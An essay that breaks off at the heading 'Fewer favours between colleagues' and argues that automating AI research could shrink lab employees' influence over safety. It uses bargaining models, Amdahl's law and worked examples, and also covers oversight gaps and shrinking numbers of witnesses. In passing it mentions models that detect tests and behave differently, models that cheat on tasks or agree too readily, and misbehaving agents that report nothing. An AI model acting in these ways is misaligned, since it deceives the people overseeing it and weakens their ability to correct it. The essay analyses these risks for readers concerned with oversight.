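# How automating AI research could reduce the influence of staff inside AI labs

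## What influence inside an AI lab is, and why it might shrink

AI labs are the companies that build the most capable AI models, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The work of producing a new model, from choosing ideas to training and testing, is called AI research and development (AI R&D). People at the labs still direct that work and can affect how safely it goes, which is one reason some people who worry about AI take jobs there. A newer argument is that their influence will shrink as AI systems take over AI R&D. If so, a career planned around influence from inside a lab would achieve less, or would be effective only for a short time.

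A lab's people fall roughly into four groups. The top leaders are the chief executive and a few other executives, who control the budgets and answer to a board. Capabilities researchers and engineers make the models more able. They design and run the training, and they manage clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Safety staff test models for dangerous abilities, study whether models behave as their developers intend, and build safeguards. Everyone else, from lawyers and security engineers to recruiters and salespeople, has less contact with the models but may see much of what the company does with them. The groups overlap, since many safety researchers also train models and technical staff often own stock.

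A lab's safety direction is its set of choices about which risks to study, which safeguards to require, and when to delay or stop. Internal influence is the power of employees below top leadership to change that direction.

### Who formally decides

Staff have little formal power. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for catastrophic risks, internal experts draft a Risk Report on its models and colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether development or deployment goes ahead. They send the decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that appoints part of the board. The board and the Trust must approve the report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily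 on marginal risk, meaning the claim that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose.

OpenAI divides the work in a similar way. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. When OpenAI announced the committee's independence in its *Update on safety and security practices*, the members were a machine-learning professor, the head of the website Quora, a retired general and a former Sony lawyer.

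Neither arrangement gives ordinary staff a vote, and staff don't control the rules either. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023. Under the current version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes for the board to approve.

### Five channels of influence

Staff influence therefore runs through informal routes, or through formal ones that end in advice. Five channels cover most of it.

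The least visible kind of influence comes from doing the work. Nobody can write down every choice in advance, so whoever carries out a task settles its details. For example, people who test a model for dangerous abilities have to coax the best performance out of it, because a half-hearted test would miss what a determined attacker could get from it. Anthropic's early policy set some numbers for this effort, such as using 1% of compute (the hardware and running time used to train and run models). In October 2024 the company replaced those numbers with a general requirement to match the effort that likely adversaries would make. Somebody on the testing team then had to judge how much effort that was, and a careful tester could reach a different verdict on the same model than a hurried one.

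Expert advice matters because leaders cannot check everything themselves. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company's Safety Advisory Group can recommend that it deploy a model, evaluate it further or strengthen its safeguards. The group's members lead teams, and much of what they know comes from the researchers under them. Leaders can ignore the group's advice, but doing so is somewhat harder because OpenAI also commits, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to document why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable, and the group's recommendations feed into that document.

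Staff can influence a lab by resigning, threatening to resign or refusing particular tasks. In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an essay on the power of AI researchers, a venture capitalist gives two examples from OpenAI. One group quit to found Anthropic. In 2023, staff threatened to leave together after the board fired the chief executive, and this got him reinstated.

Employees can only witness and report what they have access to. Anthropic promises to show its unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees, any of whom can object if the public version leaves out something important. Its staff can also report breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously, and if a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one board member receives it. Some AI researchers have asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate their own employer. Even before anyone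 reports anything, managers who know that colleagues are watching have a reason to be careful.

Staff can influence a lab slowly by shaping its hiring and culture. They interview candidates, train newcomers and show them by example what people may say in meetings. The Brookings essay describes an urge at some labs to hire only "true believers" and notes that employees can resist it. An interviewer who insists on a sceptical candidate may be the reason a critic takes part in a decision three years later.

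### Voice and exit

The usual vocabulary for this comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). A member who thinks an organisation is getting worse can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Managers can see from either that something is wrong, but members who use voice also tell them what it is.

Exit (leaving) and voice (speaking up) can work against each other. In Hirschman's example of a declining public school, the parents who care most about quality move their children to private schools, and the school loses the people who would have complained loudest and most precisely. A lab could lose its critics in the same way if its most worried researchers resign. But exit can also prompt voice, as Hirschman later accepted in the case of East Germany, where mass emigration in 1989 led people who wanted to stay to protest in the streets.

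In a lab, advice and reporting are forms of voice, and resignation is a form of exit. Staff also have influence through doing the work and choosing colleagues, which fit neither category well because they don't require complaining to anyone. An account of staff influence that covered only open letters and resignations would miss these two.

Leverage is the part of internal influence that comes from what the lab would lose if staff left or refused to work. It matters most obviously for exit, but it also strengthens voice, because a manager has more reason to listen to a critic who is hard to replace.

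### The older view: scarce talent gives staff power

*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020), the fullest early treatment of this idea, surveys six years of campaigning by AI researchers and technology workers, including the letter that 3,000 Google employees signed in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that Google then declined to renew. The paper opens with a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, that there are too few researchers to go around, so "researchers individually have a lot of power".

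Belfield attributes that power to authority and bargaining power. AI researchers have authority because they form what political scientists call an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about how their field works and what policy should aim at. They could also reach decision-makers. Each side has bargaining power to the extent that it can harm the other by failing to agree and can withstand the harm to itself. Belfield examines which side each of five factors from labour economics favoured.

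Four of these factors favoured staff. Technology products need constant upkeep, and companies that sell to the public fear bad publicity. Labs relied on highly skilled people who were hard to replace, and could not keep running with only a few of them. Demand for such people exceeded supply. Estimates of the talent pool ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000, and specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. Staff were also fairly willing to act. In a small British survey, 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of technology workers in general. Only the structure of bargaining favoured employers, because few staff belonged to unions and many had signed non-disclosure agreements.

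Belfield also saw ways that employees' position could weaken. Universities were training more specialists. Labs might shift from research towards implementation, which takes less skill. A larger workforce, whose members had not all met at the same few conferences, might also be less united. AI systems that do the research themselves would cause several of these changes at once, though Belfield does not list them. An agent (an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor, with little or no help) adds to the supply of skilled labour without adding anyone who might sign a letter. In an appendix, Belfield treats employees as a veto player, an actor without whose agreement the status quo cannot change, but they fit that description only as long as the work needs them.

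The Brookings essay, from late January 2025, makes the scarcity argument more boldly, claiming that losing staff could be fatal to an AI lab, though it rarely is to an ordinary technology company. Its author is very probably Roy Bahat. The essay thanks the team at Bloomberg Beta, the venture capital firm Bahat heads, and Brookings' profile *Roy Bahat* lists him as a nonresident senior fellow. A technologist had once told the author that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. By the time of the essay the number had grown, but the best researchers were earning packages of $5 million a year or more.

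The author concedes that a single employee may not be able to stop a release, that leaders control the training budgets, and that when people resign in frustration, others replace them, often with similar ideas. Even so, the essay ends with the prediction that staff power "will only grow over time" as the technology grows more powerful. The evidence for these claims is informal: an investor's own observation, conversations with researchers at several labs, and one expert's guess at a number. The author also assumes, without saying so, that building stronger models will keep requiring the same rare people, which was easy to assume in January 2025.

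### The argument that influence will shrink

The opposing argument drops that assumption. It has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Labs heed their staff partly because they need them.
2. Automation of AI R&D, meaning that AI systems do a growing share of the work and eventually perhaps all of it, reduces that need.
3. The other sources of influence weaken too. Fewer people make the small choices, know the work well enough to advise on it, see what happens, or have a hand in choosing colleagues.
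4. So safety direction passes to fewer people, chiefly the top leadership.

The word "partly" in premise 1 matters because leaders may also listen to safety staff because they share the staff's worries, or because the staff are usually right. Automation could reduce leverage without directly removing these other reasons, so the argument also needs premise 3. Some of these reasons, however, may turn out to have depended on leverage all along.

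Premise 2 could fail for a while. If one engineer can direct fifty agents, the lab loses more when that engineer walks out.

The conclusion is about how many people decide, and it leaves open whether they decide well. The Brookings essay predicts that staff will care more about risk than their leaders do, because they have less ego at stake in changing their minds and less incentive to raise the share price at any cost. This is plausible, but there can be exceptions. For example, staff who hold stock may want a release sooner than a cautious chief executive does. Still, even a careful leader makes mistakes that informed colleagues might have caught.

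Some of these steps are easier to check than others. The record of staff campaigns since 2018 helps test premise 1, because it shows whether staff who were hard to replace won more than other staff. If premise 2 is right, the effect should show up in the labs' figures on automated work, hiring and pay. Premise 3 is harder to check because no lab publishes a count of small choices made or objections raised. The best available signs are indirect, such as how much machine-written work people still review. The conclusion can be assessed only through forecasts and scenarios, because no lab yet runs its research without people.

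### Partial and full automation

Every premise depends heavily on how far automation goes. Under partial automation, where the labs are today, people direct AI agents by choosing the problems, dividing up the work and judging the results. Under full automation, AI systems do all of that, and the lab could carry on without its research staff.

Anthropic's policy gives a working definition of the second condition, a threshold for automated R&D that the company can reach in either of two ways. The first is that its models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five. The second is that AI progress runs at double its earlier pace, plausibly because of automation. Doubling means fitting two years of progress into one, so a ninefold yearly gain becomes roughly an 81-fold gain. The first route requires full automation, but a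 lab might reach the second with partial automation, while people still directed every agent. Doubled speed alone is therefore weak evidence about who holds influence.

Substitution in this sense also refers to what models could do, so a lab might reach it while still employing every researcher. The researchers' leverage would fall anyway, because the strength of a threat to leave depends on how much the lab would lose. It need not fall to zero, since a lab that had to pay five times as much to do without its researchers would still have a reason to keep them. The influence staff have through small choices, witnessing and hiring depends instead on who actually does the work, so it fades as a lab hands tasks over to models. That could begin well before the models can replace anyone completely.

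## How automation changes what a threat to leave is worth

A threat to leave is a bargaining move, so economists' models of bargaining can show how automation affects it. The lab wants its staff to keep working, and some staff want a safety change that would cost the lab money, such as another month of testing before a release. How much those staff can get depends on what each side would be left with if talks failed.

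### The bargaining model

The standard model comes from the mathematician John Nash. It predicts that two sides will settle on the terms that maximise the product of their gains from agreeing, with each gain raised to a power that stands for that side's bargaining strength. For a lab and a group of its staff, the result is this concession:

$$x = b\,(V - V_0) - (1 - b)\,(U - U_0)$$

- $x$ is the concession, measured by what it costs the lab.
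- $V$ is what the lab gets over the coming year if the group stays on present terms.
- $V_0$ is what the lab gets if the group leaves and the lab replaces it as well as it can. The difference $V - V_0$ is therefore what the departure would cost.
- $U$ is what the group gets from staying on present terms, including pay, stock and the sense of doing useful work.
- $U_0$ is what the group would get from its best alternative, such as jobs at another lab.
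- $b$ is the group's bargaining strength, a number between 0 and 1.

The lab will never concede more than $V - V_0$, because above that amount it does better to let the group leave. It usually concedes less, and the more the group would lose by leaving, the less it can get.

Suppose that a group's departure would cost the lab 100 million dollars, that leaving would cost the group 20 million, and that the two sides have equal bargaining power ($b$ = 0.5). The group can win a concession worth 50 − 10 = 40 million. If agents cut the lab's cost to 20 million, the concession falls to 10 − 10 = 0. The lab would still lose 20 million if the group left, but the group could no longer gain anything by threatening to leave. These figures may even overstate the staff's leverage. If the lab knows they would rather stay whatever it does, it can ignore the threat, and in some bargaining models they then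 get nothing.

In the formula, staff gain as much from a concession as the lab loses by granting it, which is roughly true of wages. The two amounts can differ more for safety requests. An extra round of tests may be a small burden on the lab but matter a great deal to the staff asking for it, so staff with weak leverage can still win such requests.

### The lab's fallback improves before anyone is replaced

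Automation works mainly by raising $V_0$. *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations* (Leduc and Liu, 2023) builds this idea into a model of the American economy. A firm with an empty job can hire a worker or automate the job permanently. Each quarter the firm draws a random cost of automating, and it automates if that cost is less than the benefit. The firm's gain from hiring is the value of a filled job minus the value of an empty one, and cheap automation makes an empty job more valuable because the firm may soon be able to automate it. The worker's bargaining strength stays fixed at one half, but wages still rise less in good times than they otherwise would, purely because the firm has a better fallback.

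Leduc and Liu fitted the model to US data from 1985 to 2018. When they removed the threat of automation from the model, labour market swings became 36% smaller relative to wage swings. They also compared industries over two decades and found that when computing equipment got cheaper, real wages fell more in the industries most exposed to automation.

Arnoud (2019), in *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, similarly found in American survey data that the threat of automation lowered wages even without adoption. The effect was larger where unions were stronger. The formula predicts this, because each extra dollar in the employer's fallback takes $b$ dollars off the settlement, so the strongest bargainers lose the most. This is relevant to AI researchers, who have bargained very well. Arnoud also found that experience raises wages less in jobs under threat, which would matter to senior staff.

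Both studies are about wages in ordinary jobs, though, and a researcher at an AI lab may be closer to the skilled workers in a variant of Leduc and Liu's model. In that variant, automation replaces low-skill workers but needs high-skill workers, and more automation raises demand for the high-skill group.

### Why partial automation can make staff more valuable

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, explain how automating part of a job can make the person who does the rest worth more. In an O-ring model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, the qualities of all the tasks in a job are multiplied together, so one botched task ruins the product.

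*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay on Alex Imas's blog, works through the model. A worker spreads $h$ hours evenly over $n$ tasks and does each at quality $ah/n$, where $a$ is skill. If the firm automates $k$ of the tasks at quality $\theta$, the worker spreads the same hours over the remaining $n - k$ tasks and does each of them better. Output changes from $(ah/n)^n$ to $\theta^k (ah/(n-k))^{n-k}$.

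In a simple example, a worker does two tasks, each at a quality of 1, and output is the product of the two qualities, 1 × 1 = 1. If a machine takes over one task at quality $\theta$, the worker has twice as much time for the other and raises its quality to 2, so output becomes $2\theta$. The firm gains as long as the machine is more than half as good as the worker was. If the worker then leaves, the remaining task goes undone and output falls to zero. When the machine is as good as the worker was ($\theta = 1$), the firm loses twice as much output as it would have lost before automation.

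The same model explains why the fall could be abrupt. Spending $10 million to automate one task saves little if the job has 19 others that still need a person. When only one task is left, spending the same amount to automate it saves the whole salary. A reader's comment under the essay warned that workers would become more and more valuable until they suddenly lost that value.

The effect of higher productivity also depends on whether the extra output is needed. In the essay's example, a firm has ten workers who each make one calculator a day. If each becomes able to make ten and customers want no more calculators than before, nine workers lose their jobs. An AI lab is the customer for its own research projects, and the number it can use depends heavily on how many experiments its chips can run.

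### A worked example

An imaginary lab has 100 researchers who each work 2,000 hours a year. Each project takes 90 hours of execution (writing code, running experiments, fixing bugs) and 10 hours of direction (choosing the question, judging results, deciding what to do next). The lab completes 2,000 projects a year, or 20 per researcher.

Now agents take over the execution. If the only limit is how many projects researchers can direct, each researcher can handle 200 and the lab completes 20,000. When a researcher resigns, the lab now loses 200 projects instead of 20. The researcher's leverage rises tenfold if the added projects are as valuable as the first ones, but it probably rises less, because a sensible lab does its most promising projects first.

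The tenfold ceiling is a case of Amdahl's law, which Gene Amdahl stated in 1967 about computers with many processors:

$$S = \frac{1}{(1 - p) + p/N}$$

Here $S$ is how much faster the whole project gets, $p$ is the share of the work that can be sped up, and $N$ is how many times faster that share goes. In the example, $p$ is 0.9. Agents that execute ten times as fast as people speed up the whole project 5.3 times, and agents a hundred times as fast speed it up 9.2 times. The speedup cannot exceed ten times, however fast the agents are, because people still need 10 hours to direct the work. Direction has become the bottleneck, the step that limits the speed of the whole project.

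*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the law to AI agents by assuming that some fraction of any task is new enough to need human thought. Under that assumption, people remain necessary however many agents are added. Full automation would make the assumption false, so the conclusion would no longer follow.

Two changes to the example reduce the researchers' leverage again. The first is a shortage of compute. If the lab's chips can support only 4,000 projects a year, directing them takes 40,000 hours, which is the work of 20 researchers. The other 80 can leave without reducing the lab's output. The second is that agents learn to direct projects too. If they do it at 95% of human quality, all 100 researchers can leave and the lab loses 5% of its output. That is equivalent to 200 projects, as much as the lab lost from a single resignation when direction was the only limit.

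| Who does the work | Projects a year | Lost if 1 leaves | Lost if 80 leave | Lost if all 100 leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do everything | 2,000 | 20 | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| Agents execute, people direct | 20,000 | 200 | 16,000 | 20,000 |
| Agents execute, people direct, compute allows 4,000 projects | 4,000 | 0 | 0 | 4,000 |
| Agents execute and direct, compute allows 4,000 projects | 4,000 | 0 | 0 | 200 |

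Staff leverage can therefore rise before it falls, and it starts to fall when human direction is no longer the scarce input to research. The timing depends on the lab's supply of chips as well as the quality of its agents. A lab could reach that point with today's agents if it ran short of chips, or it could take years longer if its chips kept multiplying and its agents stayed poor at choosing problems.

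The 5% figure also depends heavily on the assumption that agents' weaker direction reduces the value of each project by a flat 5%. If a project instead involves ten decisions whose qualities multiply, as in the O-ring model, agents that make each decision 95% as well as people produce only about 60% of the value (0.95^10). A full walkout would then reduce output value by about 40%, so staff could keep a good deal of leverage even if agents' judgment were only modestly worse than theirs.

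But a lab may let AI direct research before AI does it as well as staff do. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, show that a firm can do best by giving AI some steps that people do better, when those steps are part of an unbroken chain of automated ones. Decisions about direction come up throughout a research project, so they are likely candidates for this kind of automation.

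### Which input is scarce now

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes something close to the stage at which agents execute and people direct. People still set the company's research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and high-level planning makes up very little of what its agents write. The company expects the least automatable tasks to become the important bottlenecks. Unlike in the example, however, researchers were still needed for some of the execution. People stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

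The same post contains a hint that compute is tight. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted where its researchers could run its new Astra model, and within a week the chips allocated to one kind of training work on such models fell by 59%. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed chips. Researchers evidently had other experiments worth running as soon as chips became available, although we can infer little from this about how valuable those experiments were.

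Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is above 1, extra labour can make up for missing compute, for example through better-chosen small experiments. If it is near 0, a lab with a fixed supply of chips gains almost nothing from more labour, whether human or artificial. They looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek changed their mix of researchers and compute between 2014 and 2024 as wages rose relative to the price of compute.

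Whitfill and Wu's basic model gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means that labour substitutes easily for compute. Their second model allowed for the possibility that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, and it gave −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. They had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and they assumed that every lab always used a third as much compute for research as for training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a quite different estimate, that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. That later paper, which Whitfill and Wu co-authored, calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

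The worked example also depends on how much compute each project needs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If compute per project stayed the same, the limit of 4,000 projects would rise to 13,200 within a year, and the lab would need 66 directors instead of 20. A year later it could run more projects than its 100 researchers could direct, and all of them would have leverage again. If compute per project grew as fast as the chip supply, the limit would stay at 4,000 and 80 researchers would still be spare. Running the agents also uses chips, which lowers the limit.

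Losing most of its researchers would badly hurt a lab today. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include people at OpenAI and Anthropic, judge that progress would probably slow dramatically with a tenth as many researchers. They also calculate that once AI systems match experts at AI R&D, with running costs like today's, one developer's present compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that labs employ. These AI researchers would still have to wait to run experiments, but keeping the human staff would hardly shorten the wait, so $V_0$ would be close to $V$.

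### Walkouts that need many people

In the lab where compute allows 4,000 projects, a walkout doesn't reduce output until the 81st person leaves. From then on, each departure means 200 fewer projects, and if 90 people leave, output halves. So mass action still works, but a single resignation no longer reduces output, as it did at both earlier stages.

This makes organising hard. Each participant gives up pay and stock, and gets nothing in return if too few others join. The lab has to keep only 20 people, and it can afford to pay them very generously because together they direct everything it produces. OpenAI's staff reached the necessary numbers in 2023 over the firing of their chief executive, but a dispute over whether a model needs three more weeks of testing is less likely to unite four-fifths of a research department.

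Layoffs would give the remaining researchers more leverage. If a lab that needs only 20 of its 100 researchers dismissed the other 80, each remaining researcher would account for 5% of its output, and five who quit together could stop a quarter of it. A cautious lab would therefore keep some researchers it doesn't strictly need, in case the others threaten to leave.

Unlike those in the example, real researchers are also not interchangeable. Some have much better research taste, meaning judgment about which problems matter, which results to trust and when to drop an approach. If a lab depends on a dozen people for this judgment, they have leverage that their colleagues lack, and how they use it depends on what they care about.

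### Safety staff and capabilities researchers

Michael Dempsey, managing partner of the investment firm Compound, applied the scarcity argument to safety staff in *AI Safety Has 12 Months Left* (2026). A threat to leave works only if leaving creates a problem the lab can't solve another way. If AI can already do 40% of a junior safety researcher's work, and the share climbs quickly, the threat soon loses its force. Dempsey expects safety talent to stay scarce for 12 to 18 months rather than 24 to 36. He also expects OpenAI and Anthropic to go public, after which shareholders will want growth and see safety reviews as a cost. On this view, safety staff have to make anything they want to last part of how the labs make money before the labs go public.

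The essay's 40% figure is a supposition, and the 12 to 18 months is a guess that no measurement supports. In a reply to readers, Dempsey called the 12 months "a barometer" tied largely to the expected share sales.

Dempsey's claim that labs can't fully automate safety research fits awkwardly with the rest of the essay. Dempsey argues that this is partly because models can detect tests and behave differently during them. By the logic of Amdahl's law, people whose work can't be automated should become more valuable. But that follows only if the lab wants the work done well, because the harm from a departure depends both on how hard the person is to replace and on how much the lab cares about the work left undone.

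One commenter argued that if labs pay for safety research mainly to keep their star capabilities researchers happy, then safety staff never had leverage of their own, and it makes no difference whether AI can do their work. Things would change only when AI could replace the stars, and the commenter thought that by then it would be too late to matter. Dempsey partly agrees, noting in a footnote to the essay that AI researchers in general care about safety, so their willingness to leave protects safety colleagues whom the lab may value less.

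In the worked example, if the safety team resigns in protest and 15 of the 100 researchers follow, the lab loses 300 of its 2,000 projects when people do all the work. Once agents carry out the projects and only direction is scarce, it loses 3,000 of 20,000. When compute is the limit, it loses none, because it had 80 researchers to spare. The safety team's borrowed leverage therefore grows and then collapses along with that of the capabilities researchers, even if nobody has automated any safety work.

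Still, safety staff probably have some leverage. Labs' rules require tests before a release, and if the people who run those tests left, the lab would have to delay the release, break its rules or find replacements. Automating the tests would weaken this leverage. Safety staff may also have a weak bargaining position. Many of them took the job because they think it is where they can do the most good, so they would lose more by leaving than a colleague who mainly wants to build things and could do that anywhere. The lab can also fill their jobs again as long as other people want them for the same reason.

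Among other commenters, one said safety researchers have no power today, and another insisted that this was badly wrong. Part of the disagreement may come from overlooking influence that doesn't require leverage, such as reporting a breach.

Another objection was that the period Dempsey worries about doesn't exist, because once AI could do such complex work, there would be no time left in which safety research mattered. That objection looks weaker now, because by September 2026 OpenAI said it had an automated "research intern" that does well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and people there were still working on safety.

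### What rivals do

Other labs are the best alternative for most researchers. Fortune reported in June (2026) that a stream of well-known people had left Google DeepMind, some to found start-ups and others to join OpenAI and Anthropic. Moves between competitors strengthen staff in both halves of the formula. The researchers have somewhere good to go, and the lab loses more than their work, because a competitor gains both that work and their knowledge of the lab's methods. The lab would still have reason to protect that knowledge after it stopped needing their labour, at least until the knowledge went out of date.

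If the labs automate together, competitors stop trying to hire the researchers at about the time that the researchers' own lab stops needing them. $V_0$ rises and $U_0$ falls, and both changes weaken the staff's bargaining position. The labs are likely to automate at similar times because, as Chan and colleagues point out, automated R&D would give a company a major competitive edge, so none can comfortably leave it to the others. If one lab got well ahead, its researchers could still find good jobs elsewhere, but their departure would do it little harm. Staff at the labs behind it might be more valuable than ever for a while, as the only means of catching up.

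Even when agents do everything, a walkout would set a lab back by 5% of a year's progress, or about 18 days. In a close race, leaders who are afraid of coming second might concede a good deal to avoid that, but a safety delay would also set them back. A lab that compared the two over one year would rather lose all its researchers than grant a month's extra testing, though it might agree to a week. In a second year without them it would lose another 18 days, unless its agents had caught up by then.

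## How automation could cut what staff know, see and have time to contest

Staff can lose influence even if nobody thinks of leaving. To change a decision, they have to hear about it in time and understand it well enough to argue. Automation can make both harder while everyone still has a job.

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) define oversight of AI R&D as the extent to which someone understands the work and exercises informed control over it, for instance by checking what agents produce. The oversight gap is the difference between the oversight the work needs and the oversight it gets. Automation can widen this gap by leaving fewer people who understand the work, or by creating more work to check, with more errors or higher stakes. It could also narrow the gap, for example through better monitoring tools. Chan, Padarath and colleagues found little data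 on whether automation is widening or narrowing the gap.

Oversight can also improve while staff lose their influence. A chief executive with excellent monitoring tools could keep close control of a lab where nobody else had any say.

### Fewer witnesses and critics

Suppose a chief executive secretly wants the lab's models to steer users towards decisions that benefit the company. Making this change today would take many people. Some would prepare the training data, others would run the training and review the code, and testers might notice something odd in the finished model's answers. Any of them could ask what the change was for, refuse to make it or call a journalist. If agents did all this work on the executive's orders, perhaps nobody else would know.

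Some changes to a model already need very few people. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, mentions an episode at Elon Musk's company xAI. According to press reports that an xAI engineer seemed to confirm, its model Grok 3 was once instructed to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. The instruction was in the system prompt, which is text that a developer puts before every conversation and can change without any training.

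A simple calculation shows why numbers matter. If $n$ people know about some wrongdoing, and each has an independent chance $q$ of reporting it, the chance that at least one of them does is:

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

If $q$ is 2%, which is only a guess, the chance is 98% for 200 people, 18% for ten and 6% for three. Anthropic promises to show its full Risk Report to at least 200 employees.

Colleagues do not decide independently whether to speak up. People who see others keep quiet tend to keep quiet too, so a large group is less reliable than the formula implies. Members of a small group may also feel more responsible for speaking up, but reporting is riskier for them because managers can more easily work out who talked.

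Most bad decisions involve no wrongdoing. A leader may become convinced that a new training method has made the lab's models safe, and push ahead with it. If the argument for the method is very poor, a team of twenty researchers will probably notice. Teams can also convince themselves of bad arguments, but a leader who discusses the plan mainly with AI models, which can agree too readily, has less protection against such mistakes.

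A lab can also reduce how many people know about its newest models without cutting any jobs. Labs use these models internally before releasing them, and OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. Until release, only insiders can notice what a model does or what their colleagues use it for. Stix and colleagues describe three levels of access: the whole company, selected teams, or a handful of people such as the top leadership. They expect little or no meaningful oversight at the narrowest level, assuming strict non-disclosure agreements cover the people involved.

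Stix and colleagues had almost no public information about how labs actually grant access, so these are possibilities. Labs also have good reasons to restrict access. A model that can break into computer networks is probably safer with fifty users than with five thousand, and Stix and colleagues recommend tiers of access based on need and perhaps on security clearance. But the measures that protect a model from thieves and rogue employees also reduce the number of people who could report its misuse. The same report recommends that labs share test results and safety measures with cleared staff and government agencies, which would partly make up for that reduction.

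Replacing researchers would also leave a lab's other employees less informed, because people such as lawyers and salespeople learn what the models can do largely by talking to researchers.

AI could replace some of the missing witnesses. Agents leave detailed logs, and a lab can monitor them around the clock, which few people would accept for themselves. A lab could also assign some agents to audit others. Agents may not report misconduct unprompted. In *Fragments*, the software developer Martin Fowler (2026) commented on a group of misbehaving agents with no sign of a whistleblower among them. Labs might train agents to report such behavior. But a lab's leaders would still decide what the agents report and to whom, so AI auditors are likely to be a better check on other agents than on the people in charge.

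### Losing hands-on understanding

Programmers learn things about their code that they never write down. Suppose an engineer builds a filter to keep dangerous chemistry out of a model's training data and discovers, while fixing a bug, that it misses scanned documents. Six months later the model does surprisingly well on a test of chemical weapons knowledge, and the engineer can tell the testers where to look. If an agent had built the filter and the engineer had read only a summary, the filter might have been just as good, but the engineer would not have known that it missed scanned documents.

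Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that researchers could lose the detailed knowledge of their systems that they need to spot errors. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's account of automation at the company, includes remarks from two employees that are consistent with this warning. One said they had written no code for about five months. Another said that on days when everything breaks for no obvious reason, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

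Staff lose influence when they know less, because leaders take advice from people who know more than they do. A researcher who can only repeat what an agent reported tells a leader nothing the leader couldn't learn by asking the agent. Formal advisory groups have the same problem, because their members rely on what researchers tell them.

Still, people have given up this kind of knowledge before without losing control. Hardly any programmers now read the machine code their computers run. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that higher-level programming languages let developers write more complex software that still does roughly what they intend. The comparison is limited because a compiler, the program that translates such languages into machine code, follows fixed rules, while an agent makes choices its user may never have considered. How much the engineer's ignorance matters depends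 on how many such choices the agent makes and whether it mentions the important ones.

A researcher who joins a project can also ask an agent to explain the unfamiliar code, and may end up understanding the whole system better than newcomers used to. Automating routine work also frees time for checking, although researchers might spend it on making models more capable instead, as Chan, Padarath and colleagues acknowledge. A lab could test how well its staff understand their own systems to see whether automation is helping.

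### Decisions that outrun review

If a team of 20 engineers makes 100 changes to a lab's code each day and spends 20 minutes reviewing each one, each engineer spends an hour and 40 minutes a day on review. Suppose agents then raise the team's output eightfold, about the increase in code per engineer that Anthropic reported between 2024 and mid-2026. Reviewing 800 changes with the same care would take each engineer more than 13 hours a day. If the engineers did nothing but review for eight hours, they would get through 60% of the changes. If they kept to an hour and 40 minutes, each change would get two and a half minutes.

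A lab in this position can slow down, hire reviewers, skim, or hand the reviewing to AI. At Anthropic, where human review has become a bottleneck, its model Claude now checks every proposed change for bugs and security flaws. Anthropic tested these AI reviews on old changes and found that they would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Human engineers had missed those bugs, so AI review can improve the code.

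But human reviewers do more than find bugs. An engineer who sees that a colleague's change switches off monitoring for overnight runs may ask why, and the question may reach a manager. An AI reviewer that looks only for defects might approve the change because the code works. The lab could tell it to flag such changes, but would have to know in advance which ones people would question.

Objections also take time to prepare. Suppose a lab gives its researchers a new model every four months, and a tester suspects that the latest one cheats on certain tasks. The tester needs four weeks to reproduce the behaviour and rule out other explanations, and two more to persuade the people who decide. That leaves the lab about eleven weeks to act before the next model arrives. If automation shortens the cycle to one month, the lab will replace the model before the tester has finished making the case.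 The new model may well have the same fault, but the tester will have to show that again.

The tester can use agents too. If the agents cut the investigation from four weeks to three days, the case is ready after 17 days, and the lab has almost two weeks left. Most of those 17 days go on persuasion, because people still have to meet, read the evidence and argue about it. Leaders in a hurry may be tempted to cut this part. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, has a similar worry about society as a whole. In a podcast episode written up by Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar doubts that checks and balances that evolved at human speeds will still work at AI speeds.

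Missing one chance to object could also matter more than it does now. Chan, Padarath and colleagues note that if progress speeds up, a single decision to develop the next model could lead to a much larger jump in what AI can do.

### Fewer favours between colleagues

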